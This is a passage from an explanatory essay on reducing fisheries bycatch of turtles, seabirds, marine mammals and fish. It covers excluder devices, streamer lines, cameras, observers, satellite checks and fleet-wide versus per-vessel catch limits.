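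Many faults in turtle excluder devices come from wear or carelessness. NOAA Fisheries' *Sea Turtle Updates for the Shrimp Advisory Panel (AP)* (2025) lists bent bars as the most common fault in 2024, and also reports worn flaps that sharks had torn. Many crews in the northern Gulf had wrongly installed a permitted attachment, so a plastic pipe partly blocked the escape hole. Other faults look more deliberate, such as sewing shut a related device that lets fish out of the net. Agents issued only three penalties that year, ranging from $300 to $2,000.

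Observers on shrimp trawlers recorded six captured turtles in 2024. Of the five that NOAA Fisheries describes, four were in try nets, small nets that crews use to sample an area, and one was in a full-sized net with no excluder. This is encouraging, but observers covered only 2 to 3 per cent of fishing days in the Gulf, and crews may take more care when observers are aboard.

Dead turtles on beaches provide another check. The number of stranded turtles in the Gulf rose after the government made excluders compulsory all year round in 1991. Lewison, Crowder and Shaver (2003), in *The Impact of Turtle Excluder Devices and Fisheries Closures*, attributed the rise partly to growing turtle populations and partly to shrimping activity. They also found more strandings when compliance was low. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if excluders save turtles when crews use them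 properly.

Australia's experience is stronger evidence that excluders can work across a whole fleet. *A review of technical and operational measures to mitigate bycatch* (Breimann and Baker, 2025) reports that they cut the annual catch of turtles in the country's Northern Prawn Fishery from about 5,000 to fewer than 200, which is about as good as the best trials. Before the fleet switched to excluders, gear specialists went to sea with volunteer crews, adapted the devices to their boats and lent out excluders for trial. State of the World's Sea Turtles' *Trials and Tribulations of Turtle Excluder Devices* reports that fishers who use excluders rarely want to go back to fishing without them.

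### Louisiana refuses to enforce the rule

US shrimpers were harder to persuade. They worried about losing shrimp through the hole and about debris clogging the grid, especially after hurricanes. In 1983 the agency tried to win them over by renaming the excluder the "trawling efficiency device", since it also keeps out rubbish that can damage the net.

In 1987 Louisiana banned its own wildlife agents from enforcing the federal excluder rules in state waters, and the ban lasted 28 years. Shrimpers still had to obey the rules, but they had less reason to fear an inspection. According to House Legislative Services' *HB 668 Reengrossed* (2015), the ban was supposed to end once officials had verified certain conditions and data.

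In 2015 the Louisiana House voted 99–0 to lift the ban on state agents enforcing the sea turtle law. By then the shrimp industry also wanted the ban lifted. Louisiana Department of Wildlife and Fisheries' *Louisiana Shrimp Task Force Applauds the Passage of HB 668* (2015) records a unanimous vote for repeal by the industry's task force. Supporters of the bill quoted in AP's *Lawmakers Vote To Let State Agents Enforce Sea Turtle Law* said some big retailers had been boycotting Louisiana shrimp because of the ban.

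The repeal took effect on 1 August 2015, in the middle of the improvement shown in the table, but it can't explain all of that improvement. Across the south-eastern fleet, the share of inspected vessels in violation had already fallen from 31 per cent in April to July 2014 to 17 per cent in the same months of 2015, before Louisiana's agents had any power to enforce the rules.

Opponents of excluders have also gone to court. SeafoodSource's *US appeals court rejects challenge to turtle excluder device requirements in Louisiana* cites an official estimate that skimmer trawls and two similar kinds of gear catch 7,794 turtles a year in the Gulf. In April 2026, advisers to the Gulf's fishery managers asked the government to use up to $600,000 to make sure that foreign shrimp fleets protect turtles to the same standard as US fleets, according to the Gulf Council's *Shrimp Committee Report* (2026).

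Better excluders are no longer enough to protect turtles in US waters. Shrimping has declined while recreational fishing has grown, and *Modeling juvenile sea turtle bycatch risk in commercial and recreational fisheries* estimates that anglers now probably catch more Kemp's ridley and green turtles than the federally managed shrimp fleet does.

### Streamers over the hooks

Until a longline's hooks sink out of reach, birds can seize the bait, get hooked and drown. A streamer line, or bird-scaring line, runs from a high point at the stern to an object towed behind the boat, so its streamers flap above the sinking hooks. In Alaska, researchers tested streamer lines in pairs, one on either side of the hooks.

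*Lessons from seabird conservation in Alaskan longline fisheries* (Melvin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2019) covers both the trials of streamer lines and their later use in the fleet. In the trials, eight vessels set more than 7.5 million hooks during ordinary fishing in 1999 and 2000. The bycatch rate of surface-feeding birds was 88 to 100 per cent lower with streamer lines than in sets with no deterrent. The industry adopted the lines voluntarily in 2002, and the government made them compulsory in 2004.

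Melvin and colleagues then compared the fleet before and after 2002, using 23 years of observer records that covered about a billion hooks. Bycatch fell by 78 per cent, from 0.086 birds per thousand hooks to 0.019, and albatross bycatch fell by 89 per cent. They put the overall reduction at 77 to 90 per cent, only a little smaller than in the trials.

No comparison group of boats carried on without streamer lines, so other changes may have contributed to the decline. But the timing is persuasive evidence that the lines helped. The estimated number of birds killed fell from 10,554 in 2001 to 4,109 in 2002, and in the nine years before the change it had never been below 9,171. Total deaths fell by less than the bycatch rate, partly because the fleet set more hooks. Average albatross deaths fell by about two thirds, from 1,001 a year to 326.

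How well the lines work also depends on the birds. The bycatch rate of shearwaters, which can dive for bait, fell by only 31 per cent. In the Southern Ocean, more of the birds can reach deep bait. The toothfish fleet there used streamer lines, weighted lines and night setting for several years, but its bycatch fell sharply only after seasonal closures were added.

In Alaska, the improvement did not hold everywhere. After 2002 the bycatch rate gradually rose again for albatrosses in the sablefish fishery and for other seabirds in the cod fishery, where the increase was around the Aleutian Islands. By 2015 both rates were still at most about half what they had been before streamer lines. Melvin and colleagues suspect that crews used the lines less carefully because the sense of urgency had faded. Other possible causes include birds getting used to the streamers, a shortage of natural prey,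 and a change in 2013 that put observers on a wider range of vessels. A programme of free streamer lines and port visits resumed in 2015.

A few boats also did much of the harm. Between 2013 and 2015, only 28 per cent of the observed sablefish vessels and 33 per cent of the cod vessels caught any seabirds. Three vessels caught 46 per cent of the 94 albatrosses taken in the sablefish fishery, and three caught 78 per cent of the 18 taken in the cod fishery. With so few birds, bad luck could explain some of this. Observers rarely sailed on the same vessel in consecutive years, so nobody could tell whether the same crews kept catching many birds. If they did, helping or punishing a few skippers might achieve more than a new rule for the whole fleet.

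### Why longliners were easier to persuade

The grid began as a shrimpers' tool, so it is at best half true that government scientists imposed an outsider's invention on the shrimpers. In 1987 the agency approved several excluders that shrimpers had designed, including the Georgia Jumper, by Sinkey Boone of Darien, Georgia. Louisiana passed its ban that same year.

The jellyball shooter suggests a better explanation. Shrimpers used it willingly because jellyfish were sometimes so thick that shrimpers could not fish without it. Turtles interfere with fishing much less often. The remedy was much the same for both, but H (the operator's own losses from the harm, in the first section's sum) was large for jellyfish and small for turtles.

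Shrimpers also had reason to suspect that the excluder would reduce their catch. In the agency's 1981 field trials, the shrimp catch either showed no significant difference or increased. But one later design, made of netting, lost about 20 per cent more shrimp than a hard grid did. Results in other trawl fisheries vary too. Breimann and Baker describe one Mediterranean trial in which the commercial catch was unaffected and another, in the Adriatic, in which the average loss was 19.7 per cent. A skipper who thinks an excluder is costing him money may be right about his own boat, even if the average loss across the fleet is close to zero.

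Longline crews had much more to gain from using streamer lines. The lines saved bait that birds would have stolen, did not reduce the catch of fish, and were free. Crews also risked the closure of a fishery worth $300 million a year if they killed more than a handful of endangered short-tailed albatrosses. They had good reason to trust the trial results, because industry leaders had chosen which devices to test and helped run the trials.

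Streamer lines have done better than the excluder, even though crews can more easily avoid using them. The excluder stays in the net from one tow to the next, and an inspector can measure it at the dock, whereas a crew can leave a streamer line in a locker and no one in port can tell whether it was used. This suggests that how much a device helps or burdens the operator matters more than how hard it is to disable, although two cases can't settle the question. The Medina panel, which saved crews time and spread voluntarily, fits the same pattern.

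Even an inexpensive device needs some supervision. Cox and colleagues found that successful measures against bycatch had three things in common: long collaboration between the industry, scientists and managers; monitoring before and after the change; and enforcement or incentives to make crews comply. Alaska had all three. Other regions have barely begun to use protective devices. Trawlers account for more than half of the fishing effort in north-west Africa, but *Assessing Loggerhead Turtle Exposure to Fisheries in Northwest Africa* concludes that probably only two countries there use excluders.

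### Lights, sounds and magnets

Streamer lines are one of many devices meant to warn or frighten animals away from fishing gear. Most of the others have worked for some species in some places, but few have worked consistently. Across 116 studies published between 1991 and 2022, lights on gillnets were the only technology that significantly reduced bycatch of all four main groups at risk: marine mammals, turtles, seabirds, and sharks and rays.

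Green lights reduced the bycatch of cormorants in Peruvian gillnets by 85 per cent, but white lights in the Baltic increased the bycatch of long-tailed ducks. Pingers, small underwater sound alarms, have a similarly mixed record. Hamilton and Baker (2019), in *Technical mitigation to reduce marine mammal bycatch and entanglement*, count them among the successes because they reduced the gillnet bycatch of some small whales, dolphins and porpoises. But some seals and sea lions learn to associate the sound with food, and in two studies they approached or attacked nets more often when the pingers were on.

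Magnets and special metals are meant to disturb the electrical sense that sharks use to find prey. In one experiment, treated hooks caught 930 spiny dogfish, a small shark, while ordinary hooks caught 1,296. The difference was statistically significant, but a device that still allows 72 per cent of the catch won't do much for a threatened species. Many other experiments were probably too small to be conclusive. Only seven of the 116 studies reported that the researchers had worked out in advance how much data they would need.

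Unlike a grid of steel bars, a deterrent works only while the animal keeps reacting to it. Breimann and Baker describe an experiment in which researchers played recorded turtle calls to wild green turtles. One call produced a reaction in 94 per cent of them, but the responses weakened after the third playback. Nobody had yet tried the calls on fishing gear. Animals may take much longer than a short trial to get used to a deterrent, so one that does well in the trial may stop working after a fleet has bought it.

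## What changes when someone is watching?

A camera on a fishing boat reduces bycatch only if the crew behaves differently because of it, or if officials act on what it records. Monitoring reveals deaths that crews would otherwise have left out of their reports, and it may also persuade crews to kill fewer animals. The first effect raises the official figures and the second lowers them. Suppose a fleet has been reporting a third of the birds it kills. If cameras lead it to report all of them and also to kill half as many, reported deaths rise by 50 per cent.

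### More deaths in the logbook

New Zealand has required commercial fishers to report captures of protected species since 2008, and in August 2023 it began a national rollout of cameras on fishing boats. By 1 April 2024, reported albatross interactions had risen to 3.5 times their level between 2018 and the arrival of the cameras, and reported dolphin captures to 6.8 times, according to the news site Newsroom. These figures come from the crews' own reports, not from the footage. *Dolphin reports soar as cameras increase*, a later article in the Otago Daily Times, put the increase for dolphins at six times.

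The boats are very unlikely to have started catching nearly seven times as many dolphins just as the cameras arrived, so most of the increase probably comes from better reporting. In RNZ's *Fishers more 'vigilant' with reporting after on-boat cameras introduced* (2024), the head of the trade body Seafood New Zealand said that crews were mostly being "much more vigilant" about reporting, though he noted that the figures covered only part of a year. Greenpeace said the earlier figures reflected mass under-reporting. They disagree about the crews' motives, but both explanations mean the old figures were too low.

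The multiples probably overstate the cameras' effect, because reporting had begun to rise before the rollout. Crews of surface longliners, which catch tuna and swordfish, reported 0.067 seabirds per thousand hooks in 2018 and 0.173 in 2022, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries' *Annual Report to the Commission Part 1* (2026). A comparison with the average of those years therefore counts some of that rise as an effect of the cameras.

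An earlier trial allows a better comparison, because some boats in the same fishery had no cameras. In *Increased fisher-reporting of seabird captures during an electronic-monitoring trial*, Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham (2020) studied bottom longliners, which set their hooks near the seabed, off the north-east of the country. Nine boats that fished for snapper volunteered to carry cameras at some point between late 2016 and 2018. On trips without an observer, their crews reported catching 0.0044 seabirds per thousand hooks before the trial and 0.0089 during it. On boats outside the trial, the reported rate fell from 0.0023 to 0.0015.

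Reporting on the trial boats was an estimated 1.6 times as high with cameras as without, after adjusting for season, area and differences between vessels. The plausible range was 0.9 to 2.9, so the data from those boats alone don't rule out the possibility that cameras had no effect. For the whole fleet, the estimate was 2.2 times, with a range of 1.4 to 3.8.

Before the trial, crews on the participating boats that fished for bluenose, a deeper-living fish, set 3.1 million hooks without an observer and reported no seabirds. During the trial, they set 664,000 hooks and reported 26 seabirds, a rate that would have meant about 120 in the earlier period. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham considered the bluenose data too patchy for a statistical estimate, but it is hard to believe that the crews had caught none before the trial.

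Reviewers watched footage from only 812 of the trial's 4,656 sets, or about one in six. That may be enough to worry a crew. If reviewers pick sets at random at that rate, a crew that hides a bird on each of ten sets has about an 85 per cent chance of having at least one of those sets reviewed. But fear may not be why reporting improved. Tremblay-Boyer and Abraham point out that crews in the trial also heard more about the seabird problem and had more contact with officials.

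An observer's presence seems to matter even more. Before the trial, crews on the other snapper boats reported seabirds at about 13 times the usual rate when an observer was aboard, but so few trips were observed that the true multiple could be anywhere from 4 to 42. The estimate also did not adjust for where the boats fished. If observers tended to sail where there were more birds, the crews would have had more to report.

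### Were the old estimates too high?

Uneven observer coverage distorted capture estimates for the black petrel, the seabird that New Zealand's fisheries put most at risk. Government scientists estimate total captures by extrapolating from observed trips. Meyer and Hickcox (2023), in *Comparing results of black petrel capture interactions with bottom longlines*, found that observers had covered 11 per cent of sets made 100 to 150 kilometres offshore but only 4 per cent of those within 25 kilometres of the coast. Black petrels are most common offshore, at the edge of the continental shelf, so the models overpredicted captures.

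Cameras covered the fleet more evenly. When Meyer and Hickcox added the camera data, the estimates fell, but only partway, because the models still relied on two decades of observer records. In a simulation with 74 true captures, reviewing a tenth of the footage gave an estimate of 89, and reviewing half gave 80.

Fishers' own reports were fairly reliable on trips with an observer or a camera, even if nobody had reviewed the footage, but not on unwatched trips. In the 2019–20 season, crews on unwatched trips reported 11 black petrels, while the model estimated 89. Meyer and Hickcox accept that the estimate is probably too high but still attribute most of the gap to under-reporting.

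Some of the gap may be because crews didn't know which bird they had caught. Over four seasons, crews reported 18 black petrels on 8.8 million hooks set under cameras whose footage nobody reviewed, and 18 on 32.6 million hooks set with no monitoring. But for all seabirds combined, crews with cameras reported about 0.16 birds per 10,000 hooks and unwatched crews about 0.15. Unwatched crews might leave out the most threatened species on purpose. They might equally write "petrel" because they can't tell one dark petrel from another and have no reason to learn.

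Cameras miss few birds. In a trial that Meyer and Hickcox describe, reviewers of the footage spotted 89 per cent of the dummy birds that researchers had attached to longlines, and 94 per cent after watching more than once. Fishing companies mostly object to cameras for other reasons. RNZ quotes Sanford's acting head, who complained about the cost and about "state surveillance" of crews at work. Sealord's head said that cameras, unlike observers, can't collect biological samples.

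### Checking night setting by satellite

Satellites can show when a crew sets its hooks, so nobody has to go on board to check. In much of the southern oceans, tuna longliners must use two of three measures: bird-scaring lines, weighted lines and night setting. Night setting works because albatrosses are mostly inactive in the dark. A crew that chooses it must put out the whole line between nautical dusk and nautical dawn, when the sun is at least 12 degrees below the horizon.

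Kroodsma, Turner and colleagues (2023), in *Global prevalence of setting longlines at dawn highlights bycatch risk*, worked out when longliners set their lines from the position signals that many ships broadcast to avoid collisions. A longliner sets its line at a steady speed, a little slower than when travelling, and then usually waits several hours. It hauls the line back along a similar path, more slowly and less evenly. The researchers labelled these stages on the tracks of 65 vessels and trained a neural network to recognise them. They could then compare the time of each set with the position of the sun.

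Between 2017 and 2020, the network identified 1.45 million sets by about 4,900 vessels. Only 3.1 per cent took place entirely at night. The estimated start and finish times can be an hour or two out, but trimming an hour from both ends of every set raises the figure only to 5.3 per cent. Many of the other crews were fishing where no seabird rules apply, and others could choose different measures, so they didn't necessarily break the rules. But even in the regions with seabird rules, the share was only 5.5 per cent.

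The comparison with observers' records is more worrying. The table gives some of the fleets that Kroodsma and colleagues examined.

| Fleet and year | Effort at night, according to observers | Sets entirely at night, by satellite | Sets mostly at night, by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, 2017 | 95 per cent | 1.4 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Korea, 2017 | 0.5 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 21 per cent |
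| New Zealand, 2019 | 97 per cent | 39 per cent | 59 per cent |
| Taiwan, 2020 | 57 per cent | 15 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Japan, 2020 | 53 per cent | 7 per cent | 62 per cent |

Part of the gap comes from how night setting is defined. If a crew starts setting at midnight and finishes an hour after dawn, most of its hooks go out in the dark, but the set isn't entirely at night. Japanese crews switch from night setting to weighted lines shortly before dawn, so observers may have recorded night setting for sets that ran into daylight. This could explain the whole gap in Japan's 2020 figures.

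Kroodsma and colleagues think the most likely explanation overall is that crews behave differently when an observer is aboard, but this can't fully explain the 2017 data for Taiwan. Observers covered about 12 per cent of that fleet's effort. If 95 per cent of the observed effort really took place at night, roughly 11 per cent of the fleet's sets should have been mostly at night, even if every unobserved crew fished by day. The satellite data showed 3 per cent. Either the observers' records were wrong or many observed vessels were missing from the satellite data. A better test would compare the same vessel's tracks on trips with and without an observer.

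*A new method using AIS data to obtain independent compliance data*, an earlier analysis of more than 300 longliners, reached a similar result. It found that in areas with seabird rules, at most about 15 per cent of sets overlapped with daylight by less than two hours, and the share that fully met the definition of night setting could have been below 5 per cent. Fishing countries had reported between 29 and 85 per cent, according to Global Fishing Watch's *The Tale of the Albatross and the Algorithm*.

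*Adjusting time-of-day and depth of fishing provides an economically viable solution* examined camera records from a Pacific albacore tuna fishery. Of 764 sets in areas with seabird rules, only 13 per cent counted as night setting. All but one of the 764 began after dusk, but on average they began more than seven hours after it, and most continued past dawn even though the crews had cameras on board. Some crews may have been relying on other permitted measures, but many could comply just by starting earlier. The albacore catch did not differ significantly between the types of set compared.

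### South Georgia's toothfish fleet

An observer sails on every vessel in the longline fishery for Patagonian toothfish at South Georgia, an island in the Southern Ocean, so crews can't behave well only on observed trips. In 1996 the fishery killed more than 5,000 birds, mostly black-browed albatrosses and white-chinned petrels. *Mitigating the impact of longline fisheries on seabirds* (Collins, Hollyman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the bycatch rate has since fallen from 0.59 birds per thousand hooks to less than 0.01.

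The fishery's rules come partly from the island's government and partly from CCAMLR, the international commission that regulates fishing in the Southern Ocean. CCAMLR's *Reducing by-catch and the incidental mortality of birds and seals* describes how the rules developed. In 1991 the commission told crews to weight their lines so the bait sank faster. Over time it also required bird-scaring lines and restricted the dumping of fish waste. From 1995 every longliner had to carry an independent observer. Crews also had to set their lines at night, and the fishing season moved to winter, when many of the birds have migrated.

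Observers alone can't have been enough, because the rule that put them on every vessel was already in force when the fishery killed those 5,000 birds in 1996. Collins and colleagues find compelling evidence that the winter season was a major factor, since most of the deaths had occurred in April and early May. A closed season is also much easier to enforce than a rule about how to set each line, because officials only need to know whether a vessel is fishing.

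The observers probably mattered more for the other measures. A crew can set its line at the wrong hour or leave off some of the weights without anyone ashore knowing. Collins and colleagues say that full coverage encouraged high compliance. According to *The Impact of Predation by Marine Mammals on Patagonian Toothfish Longline Fisheries*, observers watched more than 87 per cent of the lines set between 1996 and 2012, so full coverage didn't mean that someone watched every hook. But a crew that knows the observer may appear on deck at any time has little to gain from cheating on the rest.

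Marked hooks extend the monitoring to birds that no observer sees. Some albatrosses and petrels carry fishing gear back to their colonies, where researchers find it around the nests. Unmarked gear is almost useless as evidence. *Where do the hooks come from?*, from the secretariat of ACAP, an international agreement on albatrosses and petrels, describes an attempt to match 241 pieces of gear from nest sites at South Georgia with samples from four fisheries. The researchers could not assign most of the pieces to a fishery, let alone a vessel, because the fleets bought their gear from the same manufacturers. A mark unique to one vessel identifies the source, which raises the chance of detection (p in the first section's sum) long after the vessel has left. Collins and colleagues say that marked hooks have helped to encourage compliance, but the effect would be hard to quantify.

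As with the measures that protected dolphins, many of these measures began at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The observers' own effect can't be tested independently either, because they supply the count of dead birds and there is no equally good count from vessels without observers.

The closest thing to a comparison group is the tuna fleet in the south-western Atlantic. *Spatial segregation and bycatch risk as potential drivers of population trends* reports that the fleet must use two measures against seabird bycatch south of 25°S, but that observers cover less than 5 per cent of its fishing and its bycatch rates remain relatively high. This would fit with rules achieving little without observers. But the rates could also be high because tuna longlines hang near the surface, where birds can reach them more easily than lines that sink to the seabed, and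 because the tuna fleet has fewer rules to follow.

Illegal fishing makes the regional decline in bird deaths harder to interpret. CCAMLR says reported deaths across its waters fell from an estimated tens of thousands a year to fewer than 100, but part of the original toll came from unlicensed vessels, which carried no observers and probably ignored the seabird rules. GSGSSI, the government of South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands, says such vessels killed thousands of birds a year there before it began to license the fishery in 1998. According to COLTO, an industry body for licensed toothfish companies, the illegal vessels still fishing in the region switched from longlines to gillnets after 2006, which ended the seabird deaths attributed to them. Bird-scaring lines and observers did not cause that part of the decline.

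### New Zealand's stricter rules

Revealing harm can also reduce it by changing the rules. In early 2024 New Zealand's fisheries officials were deciding how to protect seabirds from surface longliners. The existing rules let crews use either hook-shielding devices, which cover the point of the hook while it sinks, or any two of bird-scaring lines, weighted lines and night setting. According to Newsroom, officials had favoured only a marginal improvement, but they delayed the decision to consider the higher numbers of seabird captures that crews were reporting with cameras on board.

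Officials then chose the strict option. Since 1 October 2024, every surface longliner in New Zealand waters has had to use either hook-shielding devices on every hook or the other three measures together. Officials also had other evidence, so the new reports may not have determined their choice.

In 2025, the first full year under the rules, crews reported 184 captured seabirds, down from 316 in 2024, according to the Ministry for Primary Industries. The rate fell by 39 per cent, from 0.201 to 0.123 birds per thousand hooks, so reduced fishing explains little of the decline. Changes in reporting probably don't explain much of it either, because the whole fleet carried cameras in both years. In 2025, crews reported 97 per cent of the protected animals that reviewers found in the footage.

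*Early signs seabird protections are working* (2026), from the conservation group Live Ocean, reports a larger drop. Seabird deaths between January and March fell from 144 in 2024 to 17 in 2025 and 5 in 2026, and albatross deaths fell from 111 to 3 over the two years. But subtracting the first-quarter deaths from the annual captures leaves about 172 birds for the rest of 2024 and 167 for the rest of 2025. This comparison is rough, because the annual figures include birds that crews released alive and the new rules already applied in the last three months of 2024. Even so, it suggests that nearly all of the improvement in 2025 came in the first three months. An unusually bad summer in 2024 could have produced much the same pattern.

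If the improvement lasts, it will still be hard to tell whether the rules, the cameras or the equipment caused it. Seafood New Zealand's *New fishing rules reflect fishers’ proactive actions* argues that many crews in areas with a lot of seabirds were already doing what the rules require. An official review had found that few vessels followed the stricter standard while it was voluntary. The government has also helped pay for hook-shielding devices, which crews used for about 61 per cent of their fishing in 2025. This funding lowered C, the cost of avoidance, at about the same time as the cameras raised p.

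Outside this fleet of 16 vessels, the figures look worse. *Seabird deaths plummet in fleet subject to conservation rules, but rise overall* (Cooper, 2026) cites a news report that, in the year to March, seabird bycatch across New Zealand's whole fishing sector reached its highest level since at least 2019. Other fleets may be killing more birds, but cameras have also been installed on more boats, so crews may be reporting a larger share of the birds they catch.

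## Does a limit work better on the fleet or on each vessel?

Most of the seabird rules in South Georgia and New Zealand told crews what equipment to use and when to fish. A limit on deaths leaves those decisions to the crew and restricts only how many animals die. Officials who set one have to decide how many deaths to allow and who must stop fishing when the limit is reached.

### How many deaths are too many?

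US law contains a formula for marine mammals called potential biological removal. It gives the largest number of animals that people can remove from a population each year, on top of natural deaths, while still letting it reach or stay at a healthy size:

removal level = Nmin × ½Rmax × Fr

Nmin is a cautious estimate of the number of animals, Rmax is the fastest rate at which the population could grow if it were small, and Fr is a recovery factor between 0.1 and 1. For 10,000 animals that could increase by 4 per cent a year, with a recovery factor of 0.5, the removal level is 10,000 × 0.02 (half of Rmax) × 0.5, or 100 animals a year.

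Scientists take Nmin from the low end of the range of estimates, so an imprecise survey produces a lower removal level. For species in trouble, the recovery factor reserves more of the population's growth for recovery. Taylor, Scott and colleagues give 0.1 as the default for endangered species, which would cut the 100 animals to 20. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Frequent Questions*, the aim is a 95 per cent probability of meeting the law's goals despite the uncertainty.

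The formula protects populations rather than individual animals. In the simplest model of population growth, growth slows steadily as numbers rise. Under that model, if people kill 1 per cent of the animals in the example every year, the population settles at three quarters of the number its habitat can support, and the killing can continue indefinitely. If the population doubles, so does the removal level. The law also has a stricter goal of bringing deaths in commercial fisheries close to zero. *Marine mammals*, a federal rule, normally sets the threshold for an insignificant number of deaths at a tenth of the removal level, or 10 animals a year in the example.

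Congress adopted the formula in 1994. Before that, officials generally waited for evidence that a population had declined. NOAA Fisheries says scientists needed 17 years of data to show that the tuna fishery had depleted the dolphins of the eastern tropical Pacific.

The removal level is a benchmark and does not itself stop anyone from fishing. When deaths in commercial fisheries exceed it, NOAA Fisheries must convene a team to help draft a plan to bring them back below that level within six months. The agency doesn't generally divide the number among causes of death, let alone among vessels, so a captain who knows that 100 animals may die this year still has no particular reason to avoid killing the next one.

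### What one crew gains

Suppose that 100 vessels share a limit, and the fishery closes when they reach it. A crew can avoid one animal by moving to another fishing ground, which costs the crew 1,000 in fuel and lost time. This keeps the fishery open a little longer and earns the fleet an extra 5,000, of which the crew's share is 50.

If all 100 crews avoided one animal each, every crew would spend 1,000 and gain 5,000. But a crew that left the work to the other 99 would gain 4,950 and spend nothing. With these figures, a crew profits from avoiding an animal only if the fleet has fewer than five vessels.

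If each vessel has its own limit, the crew that avoids an animal keeps the whole 5,000 and is 4,000 better off, whatever the others do. The lost fishing is the punishment (F) in the first section's sum, and a shared limit divides it by the number of vessels.

A shared limit can even make matters worse. If crews expect the fishery to close early, each wants to catch as much as possible first. Holland and Martin, two economists who have studied Pacific whiting, note that this race can raise bycatch rates and leave some of the target fish uncaught.

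All of this depends on the limit being low enough that the fleet could reach it. Otherwise, avoiding an animal doesn't let anyone fish more under either system.

### Alaskan trawlers find they could avoid halibut

A 2008 rule change for Bering Sea trawlers provided a real test. The vessels fish for yellowfin sole, rock sole and other bottom-living fish, and they also catch halibut, which they may not keep. Until 2008 the whole fleet shared quotas for target fish and limits on halibut. Abbott, Wilen and Reimer report in *Technology or Incentives?* that fishing for a target species usually closed because of a halibut limit. In 2006 officials closed the rock sole and flathead sole fishery three times, on 21 February, 13 April and 8 August.

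From 2008, owners could put their shares of the target fish and the halibut limit into a cooperative, which decided how to divide them. Seven companies formed the first cooperative with sixteen vessels, so the legal limit applied to a small group. Split among seven companies, the 5,000 in the example would still come to only about 714 each, so members needed a way to hold one another to account. In practice, each vessel became responsible for its own catch of both target fish and halibut.

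Abbott, Haynie and Reimer (2015), in *Hidden Flexibility*, compared the fleet's catches haul by haul before and after the change. The catch shifted substantially from bycatch species to valuable target species, and the ratio between the two became much steadier. The companion work on rock sole found that crews caught substantially more of it while catching less halibut.

Crews achieved this mainly by changing where and when they fished. They left areas rich in halibut, were more likely to move on after a haul that contained a lot of it, and fished less at night, when halibut bycatch is higher. In a summary for NOAA Fisheries, Abbott, Haynie and Reimer stress that crews could have done all of this before 2008 but did not.

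Catches under shared quotas showed only what crews did when selectivity earned them very little, so they are a poor guide to how selective crews could be. In a long-running argument over individual limits, critics had used those catches to conclude that trawlers couldn't control the mix of species in their nets. They predicted that individual limits would lead to illegal dumping and leave much of the target fish in the sea.

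The study had no comparison fleet under the old rules, and changes in the abundance of sole or halibut could explain part of the shift. The reform also made vessels accountable for halibut at the same time as it guaranteed them a share of the sole. Before 2008, a crew that left a good sole ground to avoid halibut lost the sole to its competitors. Afterwards, competitors could not take its share, so it lost less by moving. It is therefore hard to say how much the halibut limit would have achieved without the guaranteed share, although neither change gave crews new equipment.

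The West Coast bottom trawl fishery provides similar evidence. It moved responsibility for its catch limits from the fleet to individual vessels in 2011, and Caroline Hamilton found in an honours thesis that halibut bycatch then fell significantly.

### Sharing the risk of bad luck

An individual limit is fair if a careful crew can expect to stay under it. Tuna captains can mostly stay under their Dolphin Mortality Limits, because good technique frees nearly every dolphin. Staying under a limit is harder when bycatch is rare and comes in unpredictable bursts.

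Suppose 100 equally careful crews each catch an average of one protected animal a year. If each crew must stop fishing once it has caught three, about eight will have to stop in a typical year through bad luck alone. If they share a limit of 300 instead, they will almost certainly catch fewer than 150 in total, so nobody will have to stop. But a shared limit also lets a careless crew use up the others' allowance.

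Trawlers that fish for Pacific whiting off Washington, Oregon and California have tried to combine the benefits of fleet and vessel limits. They sometimes catch Chinook salmon and several kinds of rockfish that were recovering from severe depletion. *Bycatch Quotas, Risk Pools, and Cooperation in the Pacific Whiting Fishery* (Holland and Martin, 2019) describes the "risk pools" that the industry set up after catch shares began in 2011. Members combine their rockfish quotas but must follow rules that reduce the risk of using them up.

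The boats that land their catch ashore run their pool rather like an insurance scheme. For most rockfish species, a boat puts half of the quota it contributes into a common reserve and keeps the other half for its own use. Once it has used up its own half, it can draw on the reserve if its bycatch rate has stayed within 120 per cent of a base rate, which is the members' total rockfish quota divided by their total whiting quota. A boat that exceeds the 120 per cent limit must stop fishing for seven days or contribute more quota. Heavy users may also have to pay for each pound of rockfish.

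Boats that deliver to motherships, which are floating factories, pool all of their rockfish quota. Their cooperative controls behaviour more directly, since every boat in that part of the fishery belongs to it and has signed its contract. The cooperative has closed nine areas totalling nearly 2,000 square kilometres, and it restricts fishing at night. If the group around one mothership exceeds 125 per cent of the base rate over three days, the whole group has to move. A private company, Sea State, receives the observers' data and tells the boats every day where the bycatch is.

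These rules changed what crews did. The mothership boats made 6.9 per cent of their tows at night between 1999 and 2010, but only 0.17 per cent between 2011 and 2014. The trawlers that process their own catch apparently had no ban on night tows, and their share rose slightly, from 25.3 to 27.4 per cent. From 2011, both groups moved further after a haul containing rockfish than they had before. The shore-based boats may have moved less far than before, as might be expected if insurance made them less careful, but the evidence is not conclusive.

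Yet Holland and Martin found no clear fall in bycatch rates for any part of the fleet. Among the shore-based boats, the rockfish rate even appears to have risen in the later years, probably because larger quotas gave crews less reason to avoid some species. The rates vary so much from year to year that a real improvement would be hard to see. Crews also say that avoiding salmon can mean catching more rockfish, and vice versa. Several rockfish populations grew during these years, so a constant bycatch rate could still mean that crews were avoiding more fish. The pools did achieve their main purpose, which was to keep bycatch within the overall limits without forcing unlucky boats to stop fishing for the year.

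### The albatross trigger

The most surprising case is Alaska's longline fleet, where a shared limit on short-tailed albatross deaths seems to have worked despite the fleet's size. According to *Solving Seabird Bycatch in Alaskan Demersal Longline Fisheries*, by Melvin, Dietrich and colleagues, more than six deaths within two years could have interrupted or closed a $350 million fishery of over 1,800 vessels. Observers recorded no short-tailed albatross deaths from 2002, when the industry adopted streamer lines, until 2006.

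The threat of closure was large for the industry but gave any one crew little reason to act. If the fleet had faced a 10 per cent chance of losing a year's fishing, and every boat had contributed equally to that risk, one boat using streamer lines would have reduced the chance of closure by less than 0.006 percentage points. The average boat had about $194,000 of sales to lose, so that reduction would have been worth about $11 to it.

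The lines were free and saved bait, so crews had reason to use them even though an $11 benefit wouldn't persuade many to buy and use a new device. The trigger probably had more influence on the industry's leaders, who had the whole $350 million to think about and could organise trials and recommend the results to everyone else. Melvin and colleagues attribute the success to the industry's collaboration with researchers and officials. A shared limit may be enough when avoidance costs almost nothing and somebody can represent the fleet. Avoiding halibut takes fuel and fishing time, which may be why the shared halibut limit did so little.

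### Two caps for Chinook salmon

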